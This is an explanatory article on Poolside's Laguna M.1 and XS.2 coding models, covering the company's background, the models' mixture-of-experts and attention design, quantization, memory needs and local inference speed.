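# Poolside's Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2 coding models

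## What did Poolside release in April 2026?

Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2 are language models for writing software, and the first models that the American company Poolside opened to the general public. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce new text, including computer code. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists M.1 at 225.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and XS.2 at 33.4 billion. M.1 uses 23.4 billion of its parameters at a time, and XS.2 uses 3 billion.

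Anyone could download the parameters of the smaller model, XS.2, and run it on their own hardware, whereas M.1 started as an online service and Poolside published its parameters only later. Alongside the models, Poolside released previews of pool, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and Shimmer, an online environment for building software. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, by Poolside's co-chief executives Kant and Warner (2026), dates its test scores 28 April 2026. OpenRouter's *Laguna XS.2* (2026), a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists the same day as the release date, so accounts that give 29 April are a day late.

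### The company

Eiso Kant, a software developer, and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, founded Poolside in 2023, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*. The company has offices in the United States and Paris. 杨 writes in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that it specialises in automating programming, above all for government and defence software.

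Such customers can require a model to run on their own premises, sometimes on machines with no outside connection. According to Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, a longer technical post that accompanied the release, serving these customers had been the company's focus until then and remains its core. A company used to installing models on customers' machines probably found it easier to offer a public download than one that sells only online access would have.

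Kant and Warner said they released the models publicly because they think the West has too few strong models that people can download and adapt, and because they expect their own models to improve faster once outsiders test their limits. M.1 had finished the main part of its training at the end of 2025, and they called it a generation behind XS.2, though still by far the more capable model. They credited both models to the roughly 60 people in Poolside's Applied Research organisation.

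The release also came a few months after a failed attempt to raise money. Poolside had closed a $500 million round in October 2024, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors. Çıtak later reported in *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round* that Nvidia might supply half of a much larger round. At the end of 2025, the founders had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The round did not come together in time and they lost the cluster, as they later told shareholders in a letter that 권 describes.

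Nvidia returned in August 2026 with a different deal. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports the terms from a letter to Poolside's investors. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, Poolside's in-house system for building models, and offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees. It also invests $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, which would buy a little under 8% of the company. Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so only the $1 billion is new capital for the company. The three founders (Kant, Warner and Margarida Garcia, who handles operations) are staying.

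According to the letter, the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff), but critics are less sure. Nvidia had already made similar deals with the chip company Groq and the hardware startup Enfabrica, and 杨 notes that some lawmakers see the Groq deal as a way around merger review.

All 109 people who received job offers from Nvidia had a part in making Laguna, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. The founders credited only 60 people in April, but both numbers could be right, because Poolside released further models in between and "involved in making" can cover more than one research department. About 100 engineers are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of downloadable models. Poolside remains independent under its founders, but much of the Laguna team has been invited to leave,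 and Nvidia, which supplied the chips used to train both models, is now also Poolside's shareholder and licensee.

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model handles text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Both Laguna models use the same vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. Poolside built it with byte-pair encoding, a standard method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. To generate text, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software around it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

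That computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the parameters are the numbers that go into it. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 is dense, and XS.2 beats it on three of the four tests in Poolside's own comparison.

The Laguna models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. In XS.2, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert processes every token. Nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as Python or databases; any division of labour among them emerges during training.

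This is why each model has two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and they largely determine how much memory it needs, since the router may select any expert for the next token. Active parameters are the ones used to process one token, and they largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. By that estimate, XS.2 needs about 6 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 billion, even though XS.2 takes up slightly more storage.

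The right models to compare with XS.2 depend on how size is measured, because it stores around 30 billion parameters but uses only about a tenth of them per token. Poolside's "weight class" is based mainly on total parameters, which groups XS.2 with dense models that do far more computation per token. Poolside likewise compares M.1 with Devstral 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. M.1 stores nearly twice as many parameters as Devstral 2 but uses about a fifth as many per token. Both measures are reasonable, but a buyer short of memory and a buyer paying for computing time will rank the same models differently.

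### Pre-training and post-training

Poolside trained both models from scratch rather than starting from another company's published model. Training had two phases. In the first, pre-training, each Laguna model processed more than 30 trillion tokens of text, predicting each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusted the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This phase used most of the text and produced a base model, which can continue a passage of prose or code but has not been trained to follow instructions.

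This teaching happens in post-training. In the stages that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* classes as imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good work. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to better attempts more likely.

### Agentic coding and the harness

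Older coding assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. In agentic coding, a person gives the model a whole task, such as a bug report, and the model works through it in many steps. It looks for the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests, finds that something else has broken and tries again. Poolside allowed up to 500 steps per task when it tested the Laguna models.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot do any of this alone. A program called the harness turns that text into action. It gives the model the task and a list of available tools. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the model's input. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches the step limit.

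Poolside released pool, the same harness it uses to train and evaluate its agents. Outside users can therefore run the models in the harness they were trained with, but the models may do worse in others. The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* (2026) reports that Poolside has acknowledged this problem in a successor, which can stray from the required format when another harness describes its tools slightly differently.

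Poolside concentrates on code because it believes that skill at coding is the route to agents that can handle any kind of knowledge work. Most agents today act through a fixed set of predefined tools, and Poolside expects this to be temporary. An agent that can write and run its own programs can combine actions, carry out several at once and build tools that nobody thought to supply. The argument is plausible, but the four launch benchmarks do not test it, since they all consist of tasks in code repositories or at a command line.

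### What people could use on the first day

Both models were free for a limited time through Poolside's API, which lets other programs send text to a model on the company's servers and receive its answer. They were also free on OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter listed XS.2 with a context window (the most text the model can consider at once) of 131,072 tokens and a maximum reply length of about 8,000 tokens. Poolside has since raised the context window of both models to 256,000 tokens.

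XS.2 was also Poolside's first model with open weights. This means that anyone may download the model's weights, or parameters, even if the data and code that produced them aren't released. Poolside put the files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and share the model, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. Poolside planned to release the base model later.

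M.1's weights were available for download only with Poolside's approval. Kant and Warner invited small teams at startups, universities and other institutions to write in and request them.

Developers install pool on their own computer and use it from the command line. It supports the Agent Client Protocol, a common standard for communication between code editors and coding agents. Shimmer requires less setup because it starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a remote server) with Poolside's agent already installed. The user can start building a web application or a command-line tool there.

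*Poolside's Laguna S 2.1*, from the venture investor Air Street Press, relays Poolside's own count that the successor model processed 450 billion tokens in its first seven days, four times as many as M.1 and XS.2 did in theirs. That implies roughly 110 billion tokens for the April pair. Access was free that week, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of lasting demand.

The table sets the two models side by side as they stood on the day of release.

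| | Laguna M.1 | Laguna XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 225.8 billion | 33.4 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 23.4 billion | 3 billion |
| Active share | about 10% | about 9% |
| Online access | Poolside's API, OpenRouter | Poolside's API, OpenRouter |
| Weights | on request | open, under Apache 2.0 |

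## How do the two models work inside?

Both Laguna models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. XS.2 has 40 layers and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and the model predicts the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

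Each expert in XS.2 has only about 3.1 million parameters, but 39 of the layers have 256 experts each. Together, these experts hold 31.4 billion parameters, or 94% of the model's total. Of the 3 billion parameters that process any one token, however, about 1.1 billion are in experts and about 1.4 billion are in attention. Attention therefore requires more computation per token than the experts do, even before counting the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text.

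### How a token reaches its experts

The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix of learned numbers (a linear layer), which gives one raw score per expert. A sigmoid function then maps each raw score to a number between 0 and 1. The router keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum, so that the eight weights add up to 1. The chosen experts process $x$, and the layer takes the weighted average of their outputs, multiplies it by 2.5 and adds the output of the shared expert, which processes every token. Poolside describes these steps in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, and its published model code, *modeling laguna*, matches the description:

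$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_i \cdot x}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}, \qquad y = 2.5 \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the row of the router's matrix that belongs to expert $i$, $S$ is the set of eight chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $y$ is what the layer adds to the token's vector.

Consider a toy layer with four experts, where the router keeps the top two and every output is a single number. Raw scores of 2.20, 0.41, −0.85 and −1.39 become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 after the sigmoid. The router keeps experts 1 and 2, so experts 3 and 4 don't run for this token. The weights are 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 for expert 1 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 for expert 2. If expert 1 outputs 2 and expert 2 outputs −1, their weighted average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.0, and adding a shared expert's output of 0.5 brings the total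 to 2.5.

Many routers use a softmax instead of a sigmoid. Softmax scores must add up to 1 across all experts, so raising one lowers the others, while a sigmoid scores each expert separately. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that softmax routers gave somewhat worse predictions than sigmoid routers at a similar balance between experts and were more sensitive to imbalance. According to the same paper, a shared expert is useful because it can hold knowledge that many tokens need, which the other experts would otherwise each have to learn.

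The multiplier of 2.5 probably makes up for the length lost in averaging. If the eight outputs are equally long vectors pointing in unrelated directions, their plain average is about 1/√8, or 35%, as long as each of them. The shared expert would then outweigh all eight together. Multiplying by 2.5 raises the average to about 88% of the length of one output. Poolside added this step for XS.2, following DeepSeek-V3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

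### Keeping the load balanced

Without any correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts receive more tokens and so more training, which makes the router favour them even more, and the rest become wasted storage. Imbalance also slows training down, because developers spread the experts over several chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, describe both problems and the usual remedy, a penalty that developers add to the training objective:

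$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $p_i$ the average score the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even split of tokens and scores gives a penalty of 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with a score of 1, the penalty is 4. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of overused experts.

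The penalty's effect depends heavily on which tokens it is computed over. Training software usually computes it over a micro-batch, the few sequences that one chip handles at a time. If those are all Python code, the penalty pushes the router to spread Python evenly over every expert, and no expert can specialise in it. Qiu and colleagues instead used the global batch, which is all the text that goes into one parameter update. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, this raised the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 41.6 to 43.5, and the experts specialised visibly by subject. A random sample from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, worked almost as well, so the gain comes from the variety of the text and not from the number of tokens.

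Poolside used the global-batch version for XS.2, leaving out padding (filler tokens with no text). That suits a coding model, since many of its micro-batches are probably almost entirely code. *laguna xs2 coding pruned 9pct*, a small hobby project that removed little-used experts from XS.2, hints that the experts did specialise. In layers 13 to 17, only 52 to 66 of the 256 experts carried 80% of the routing weight, compared with 205 if all were used equally.

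Poolside's documents conflict on M.1. The Hugging Face model card, Poolside's *Laguna M.1*, lists "auxiliary-loss-free load balancing", a method that avoids the penalty. Each expert gets a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when computing weights. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the training software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises that of underloaded ones. In the toy layer, a bias of 0.35 would lift expert 3 from 0.3 to 0.65, past expert 2. The router would then choose expert 3, but would still compute its weight from the original score, as 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

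The technical report, however, indicates that M.1 almost certainly trained with a penalty. It names the penalty from Qiu and colleagues as the method for XS.2, and its account of M.1's training problems mentions that padding tokens had counted towards M.1's load-balancing loss. It also lists loss-free balancing as one of the ways Kimi K2, another company's model, differs from Poolside's own test runs.

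The model card's wording may come from the code, which includes a bias setting for every expert. overctrl's *release notes* (2026), a copy of the notes for Hugging Face's model software, also describe the whole Laguna family as loss-free. But the biases start at zero and would stay there if Poolside never used them. Poolside may also have combined the two methods, as DeepSeek did. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using biases together with a balance loss on each sequence. The bias values in the downloadable weights could show whether M.1 used them.

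The choice between the penalty and the biases probably had little effect on quality. When Qiu and colleagues balanced over the global batch, the penalty gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.04 and the biases 8.08. Over micro-batches, the figures were 8.17 and 8.52. However, biases can fail badly when a model uses a very small share of its experts for each token. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that sent each token to one of 96 experts. The biases grew so large that they overrode the router's scores, and in the lower layers one expert received nearly all the tokens. XS.2 uses about 3% of its experts for each token, compared with 1% in that model.

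Trouble in the lower layers also helps explain why Poolside made the first layer of XS.2 dense, a choice it attributes to training stability. DeepSeek's earlier models did the same. In the first layer, a token's vector contains little context, so a router could do little more than sort tokens by word, and very common words would overload their experts. A dense layer avoids this problem because it has no router.

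### Attention in XS.2

An attention layer computes query, key and value vectors for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and those before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. The layer does this in many parallel units called heads, so one head might link a variable to its definition while another matches brackets.

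Ten of XS.2's 40 layers use global attention, in which these comparisons cover the whole preceding text. The other 30 use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 512 tokens. Each global layer is followed by three sliding ones. At the end of a 131,072-token text, each new token requires 131,072 comparisons per head in a global layer and 512 in a sliding layer. Across all 40 layers, XS.2 needs about a quarter of the comparisons per head that an all-global model would. The KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, shrinks in about the same proportion.

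Distant information can still reach every layer, because a global layer writes it into the token's vector, which the sliding layers above then use. A hackathon project, *duo laguna adapter*, estimated which heads matter most for retrieving information from far back in the text. Most were in the global layers, but a smaller group was in the sliding layers.

XS.2 also saves memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Every layer has 8 key-value heads. Global layers have 48 query heads, or six per key-value head, and sliding layers have 64, or eight per key-value head. Raschka, in *attention budgeting*, considers the varying number of query heads the unusual part of the design, since other models, including Gemma 4, already mix sliding and global layers. Query heads need more computation in a layer that covers the whole text, so Poolside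 put more of them in the sliding layers.

The two kinds of layer also handle position differently. Attention alone doesn't account for the order of tokens. Rotary position encoding fixes this by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, and this depends on the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and a setting called the base determines the slowest speed.

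Sliding layers use a base of 10,000 and rotate all 128 numbers in a head. Their slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn, far more than a 512-token window requires. Global layers use a base of 500,000, which lengthens the slowest turn to about 2 million tokens, and rotate only half of the numbers. The other half carry no position information, so a head can use them to match content the same way at any distance.

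Finally, XS.2 has a gate on every head. The layer computes a number $z$ from the token's vector and multiplies the head's output by softplus($z$) = ln(1 + e^$z$). Softplus is close to zero when $z$ is very negative, which switches the head off for that token, and it can rise above 1, which amplifies the head. The technical report, the model code and the documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, all give softplus. Poolside's model card for XS.2 mentions "sigmoid gating", which could never amplify a head, so the card is either wrong or refers to the router.

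### Which design choices made a difference?

Poolside tested the attention design through ablations, experiments that alter a model step by step to measure each change's effect. The test model had 22 layers and 16.6 billion parameters, 2.3 billion of them active. Poolside trained each version on 335 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, followed by long-context runs of 50 billion tokens. The short-context score is the average of ten benchmarks, and the scores at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens are averages of four tasks each. Each row in the table below includes the changes from the rows before it.

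| Design | 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention in every layer, full rotation, full gating | 0.5389 | 0.308 | 0.290 |
| + sliding window of 1,024 tokens in three of four layers | 0.5292 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
| + one gate per head, base of 10,000 in sliding layers | 0.5328 | 0.267 | 0.272 |
| + half rotation in global layers | 0.5425 | 0.266 | 0.284 |
| + window cut to 512 tokens | 0.5449 | 0.285 | 0.304 |
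| + 48 and 64 query heads, one dense layer | 0.5455 | 0.305 | 0.296 |

Five reruns of the baseline gave a standard deviation of about 0.0026 on the short-context average, and Poolside treats differences below about 0.005 as noise. Only two steps exceeded that threshold: sliding windows lowered the score by 0.0097, and half rotation raised it by the same amount. The remaining steps added 0.0036, 0.0024 and 0.0006. Simpler gates and a narrower window save computation, which justified adopting them without a clear gain in score.

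The cutoff of 0.005 is also a little lenient. If each run varies by 0.0026, the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.0037. The two large steps are 2.6 times that, so they are probably real. The total gain from the first row to the last, 0.0066, is only 1.8 times as large, so it is suggestive at best.

Sliding windows lowered scores more at long context, by 11% at 32,000 tokens and 8% at 128,000. The 32,000-token score stayed low through the next two changes and recovered only with the 512-token window and the final step, ending just below the baseline. The 128,000-token score ended slightly above it. Poolside gives no noise level for these averages, which are probably noisier because they cover four tasks instead of ten, so the recovery is less certain than it looks in the table.

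Oddly, halving the window improved both long-context scores. A shorter window may force a model to learn to use its global layers for anything distant, but the improvement could also be luck. The table also lacks an all-global model with half rotation, which might have improved the baseline too, since it applies to the global layers. The ablations support the claim that the final design roughly matches the original all-global one while being more efficient, but they don't rule out that sliding windows reduce quality. They also used only about 1% as many tokens as the real training run.

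### How M.1 differs

All 70 of M.1's layers use global attention, much like the first row of that table, so longer texts need more computation in every layer. The first three layers are dense, and each of the other 67 has 256 experts plus a shared one. According to Poolside's model card, the router picks 16 experts per token, twice as many as in XS.2. M.1's experts are also about four times as large as XS.2's.

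| | Laguna M.1 | Laguna XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 70 | 40 |
| Dense layers at the bottom | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers per token vector | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per token | 16 of 256 | 8 of 256 |
| Multiplier on routed output | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Global / sliding layers | 70 / 0 | 10 / 30 |
| Query heads per layer | 64 | 48 global, 64 sliding |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Attention gates | one per output number | one per head |
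| Rotation in global layers | full | half |

Several of the M.1 entries come from *Laguna M.1 GGUF* by linuxid10t, an outside developer who converted the model for use with other software and read its settings file. That file originally listed the wrong type of gate. joerowell corrected it for Poolside in *Fix gating* after noticing that the stored weights had a different shape.

The type of gate makes a large difference to model size. M.1 computes a separate gate for each of the 8,192 numbers that attention produces in a layer. Across 70 layers, these gates use about 2.3 billion parameters, a tenth of those active for each token. The gates in XS.2 use about 5 million in total.

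In its technical report, Poolside lists four notable changes between the models: the new attention design, the multiplier, the cut in dense layers and a different learning-rate schedule, which is a training change rather than a structural one. Poolside doesn't list the halving of the number of experts per token, although this roughly halves the experts' computation.

Poolside kept the newer design in the successors, XS 2.1 and S 2.1. NVIDIA's documentation page *Laguna* describes the same mix of global and sliding layers in these models, with sigmoid routing and head counts that vary by layer.

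## Can Laguna XS.2 run on a personal computer?

Poolside states on its model card for XS.2 that the model is compact enough to run on a Mac with 36 GB of memory, citing the parameter counts but not the number of bits per weight. This is true of versions that store most of the weights in about 4 bits each, but the weights of the original 16-bit model alone need almost twice 36 GB.

### The memory budget

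Poolside trained XS.2 with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so its 33.4 billion parameters take up 66.8 GB. Quantization, which means storing them with fewer bits, would reduce this to 33.4 GB at 8 bits or 16.7 GB at 4 bits.

XS.2 uses only 3 billion parameters per token, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, since any expert may be needed next. To produce a token, the chip has to read the active weights from memory, and on a personal computer this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. At 4 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 1.5 GB per token, compared with almost 17 GB if every parameter were active.

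Actual 4-bit versions are larger than 16.7 GB because each small group of weights needs a scale factor. Poolside also quantized only the mixture-of-experts layers, leaving roughly 2 billion other parameters at 16 bits. OsaurusAI's *Laguna-XS.2-mxfp4*, a third-party conversion for Apple's chips that also quantizes the attention weights, is 20.9 GB.

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights. In each layer, 8 key-value heads store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so every token adds 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 numbers per layer. Poolside stores them in FP8, an 8-bit format, at one byte each. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 0.27 GB in each of the ten global-attention layers, or 2.7 GB for all ten. The other 30 layers keep only the last 512 tokens and need about 0.03 GB together. If all 40 layers used global attention, the cache would take 10.7 GB.

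At the full context of 262,144 tokens, the cache doubles to 5.4 GB. With global attention in every layer, it would take 21.5 GB, and XS.2 could not run at full context on a 36 GB Mac, even with 4-bit weights.

The table shows the total of the two items in GB, assuming an FP8 cache. The weight sizes for Poolside's quantized versions are estimates based on the parameter counts.

| Version | Weights | With 131,072 tokens | With 262,144 tokens |
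|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 66.8 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Poolside FP8 | 35.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Poolside INT4 (partly 8-bit) | 24.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| Poolside NVFP4 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| OsaurusAI 4-bit | 20.9 | 23.6 | 26.3 |

Computer makers count memory in binary gigabytes, so a 36 GB Mac holds 38.7 billion bytes. The operating system and other programs need some of that, and by default macOS doesn't let the graphics processor use all of it. The 4-bit versions leave 9 to 15 GB free, which is enough for a code editor and a browser. The FP8 version is too large in practice, although Poolside's card for it, *Laguna XS.2-FP8*, repeats the sentence about the 36 GB Mac. Some local software keeps the cache at 16 bits, which adds another 5.4 GB at full context and makes even Poolside's INT4 version a tight fit.

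### How Poolside quantized the weights

A simple method divides a group of weights by a common scale and rounds each result to a whole number. For example, if the weights are 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.21, and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, which fit in 4 bits, the scale is 0.30/7 = 0.043 and the weights become 3, −7, 2 and 5. Multiplying back gives 0.13, −0.30, 0.09 and 0.21, close to the originals. If the group also contains a weight of 3.0, the scale rises to 0.43 and the first four weights become 0, −1, 0 and 0. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the information in its group, and much of the work in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* aims to limit this loss.

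For FP8, Poolside began with a rotation from SpinQuant, a published method. It rotates the vectors that pass between layers without changing their length, and builds the reverse rotation into the weights. The model still computes the same function, but a large value in one position is now spread over many positions. For example, in two dimensions, rotating (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1). The rotation adds no running time because it is already built into the weights.

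Each tile of 128 × 128 weights gets its own scale, based on its largest absolute value, so an outlier can only affect its own tile. The FP8 version also rounds the activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, in groups of 128. It sets their scales at run time, so Poolside didn't need sample data to choose them. Poolside measured no loss of quality compared with the 16-bit model.

Quantizing to INT4 was harder. Poolside used the same rotation, kept the activations at 16 bits and rounded the weights with AWQ, but quality still dropped noticeably. AWQ runs sample text, in this case 128 long agentic sessions, through the model to find the weights that are multiplied by large activations, then protects those weights from rounding error.

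To find out why, Poolside compared the largest activation in each layer with the median and found that outliers build up from about layer 30 of 40. Outliers cause trouble even when activations are kept at 16 bits, because the layer multiplies each weight's rounding error by the corresponding activation. Poolside therefore used INT4 only for the first 30 layers and INT8 for the last 10. Those last 10 layers take up about 8 GB, a third of the total.

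NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format. Every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, and each weight matrix has another scale. Direct conversion lost too much quality, even in a mixture with FP8, so Poolside trained the model to make up for the rounding. This process is called quantization-aware distillation. A student model rounds its weights to NVFP4 each time it makes a prediction, and training adjusts the unrounded weights until the student's next-token probabilities match those of the higher-precision teacher. Training changes only the feed-forward weights.

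For each token, Poolside saved the teacher's final vector of 2,048 numbers and recalculated the probabilities from it. Saving the probabilities themselves would have taken 100,352 numbers, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and 49 times as much storage. The distillation worked well enough that NVFP4 didn't need the rotation.

### How much quality does quantization cost?

Poolside reports only marginal losses for the final versions. In the failed attempts, losses appeared mostly on agentic coding benchmarks and much less on traditional single-question tests. Poolside points to the strict formatting that agentic work requires, and the length of the tasks probably matters too. If rounding raised the chance of a malformed command from 0.1% to 1% per step, it would barely affect a single answer, but the chance of completing 100 steps without such an error would fall from 90% to 37%. An agent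 can recover from some errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but someone who checks a quantized model with a few chat questions could easily miss the damage.

The best data on the effect of quantization come from XS 2.1, the successor to XS.2 with the same size and attention layout. Poolside's *Laguna XS 2.1-INT4* compares the quantized model with the 16-bit one on four agentic benchmarks. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt, shown with the variation between runs.

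| Benchmark | 16-bit | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 63.2 ± 1.4 | 63.4 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 48.7 ± 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5 ± 2.8 | 37.1 ± 2.7 |

INT4 scored slightly higher on three of the four, almost certainly by chance. The results rule out a large loss but not a loss of about a point. For XS.2 itself, the card for the FP8 version and Poolside's *Laguna XS.2-INT4* list only the 16-bit model's scores.

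These results also don't apply to every 4-bit version that people run on a Mac. OsaurusAI's conversion uses 4 bits for the experts in all layers, including the last ten, where Poolside found that it needed 8. Its smaller groups of weights help, but may not be enough. In *Laguna XS.2 GGUF*, linuxid10t offers a 20 GB version for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, but notes that nobody has formally checked how often this version picks the same next token as the 16-bit model.

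Reducing the precision much further causes problems. *laguna xs.2, two hacks*, a hackathon project, compressed XS.2 to 2 bits per weight, or 7.75 GiB, and ran it on a MacBook with 24 GB of memory. The model could produce commands for controlling a browser, but some of its output was strange and it used tools unreliably in a coding agent. The team had no 16-bit run to compare it with, so their setup may have caused some of these problems.

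### How fast is it?

The most useful Mac measurements are again for XS 2.1. On a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, mlx-community's *Laguna XS 2.1 5bit* generated 116 tokens per second, slowing to 88 as the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens. Its memory use peaked at 22.1 to 23.7 GB, so this version would fit on a 36 GB Mac. On the same machine, mlx-community's *Laguna XS 2.1 8bit* peaked at 33.7 to 35.4 GB, which would leave almost no memory for other programs on a 36 GB Mac. mlx-community's *Laguna XS 2.1 3bit* peaked at 14.3 to 15.9 GB.

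Cheaper Macs read memory more slowly and will generate fewer tokens per second. mlx-works' *Laguna-XS-2.1-oQ2* reports 49.2 tokens per second for a 2-bit version on an M5 MacBook Air with 32 GB, with memory use peaking at 11.5 GB. *laguna xs 2.1 mac* still lists Macs with 32 GB or less as unproven for the more common 4-bit file, which is 18.9 GiB. None of these tests used a 36 GB Mac, but the memory figures from Macs with less and more memory agree with the arithmetic above.

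XS.2 can also run on a gaming graphics card. In June 2026, Poolside shared results for the RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of its own memory. According to the post, which Backlist's *@poolsideai* (2026) reproduces, XS.2 reached about 119 tokens per second when it was entirely in the card's memory. With Luce Spark, a program by the Lucebox team, it needed only 14.6 GiB on the card and ran at about 100 tokens per second, 16% slower. So the computer must hold all the weights, but some of them can be outside its fastest memory.

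The 16-bit model can be slower even on much more expensive hardware. *Laguna XS.2 GGUF*, by poolside-laguna-hackathon, records 57 to 74 tokens per second on a 71 GB slice of an H200, a data-centre chip. At 16 bits, the chip has to read about 6 GB for every token, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

Speculative decoding can raise these speeds. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and XS.2 checks them all in one pass and keeps only those it accepts, so the quality stays the same. Engineers at Red Hat trained such a draft model, called DFlash, with five layers and 0.6 billion parameters. vLLM (2026) reports a speedup of two to three times.

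That is plausible given Poolside's model card, which reports an acceptance rate of about 70% per position on coding tasks, with up to seven guesses at a time. If each guess has an independent 70% chance of being accepted and XS.2 discards everything after the first rejection, a pass yields 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁷ ≈ 3.1 tokens on average, including one that XS.2 supplies itself. Drafting the guesses takes up some of the time saved. The gain may be smaller on a personal computer, because processing eight tokens together can require up to 64 different experts in a layer instead of the eight needed for one token, and the chip has to read them all.

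In *New Model*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user ran the NVFP4 version with DFlash on two linked DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. The model generated 70.9 tokens per second for a single request, or 57.1 when about 8,000 tokens of text came before it. With four requests at once, it generated 169.7 tokens per second in total. It also passed 55 of 69 tool-use scenarios, with seven partial passes. Another user found XS.2 similar to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model of about the same size, but less wordy, while a third ran separate tests and found it a fair bit worse.

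### Early faults in local software

Ollama, a program for downloading and running models on a personal computer, offered XS.2 with a one-line command at release. Other local software took longer to support the model because its sigmoid router, two kinds of attention layer and gates all needed new code.

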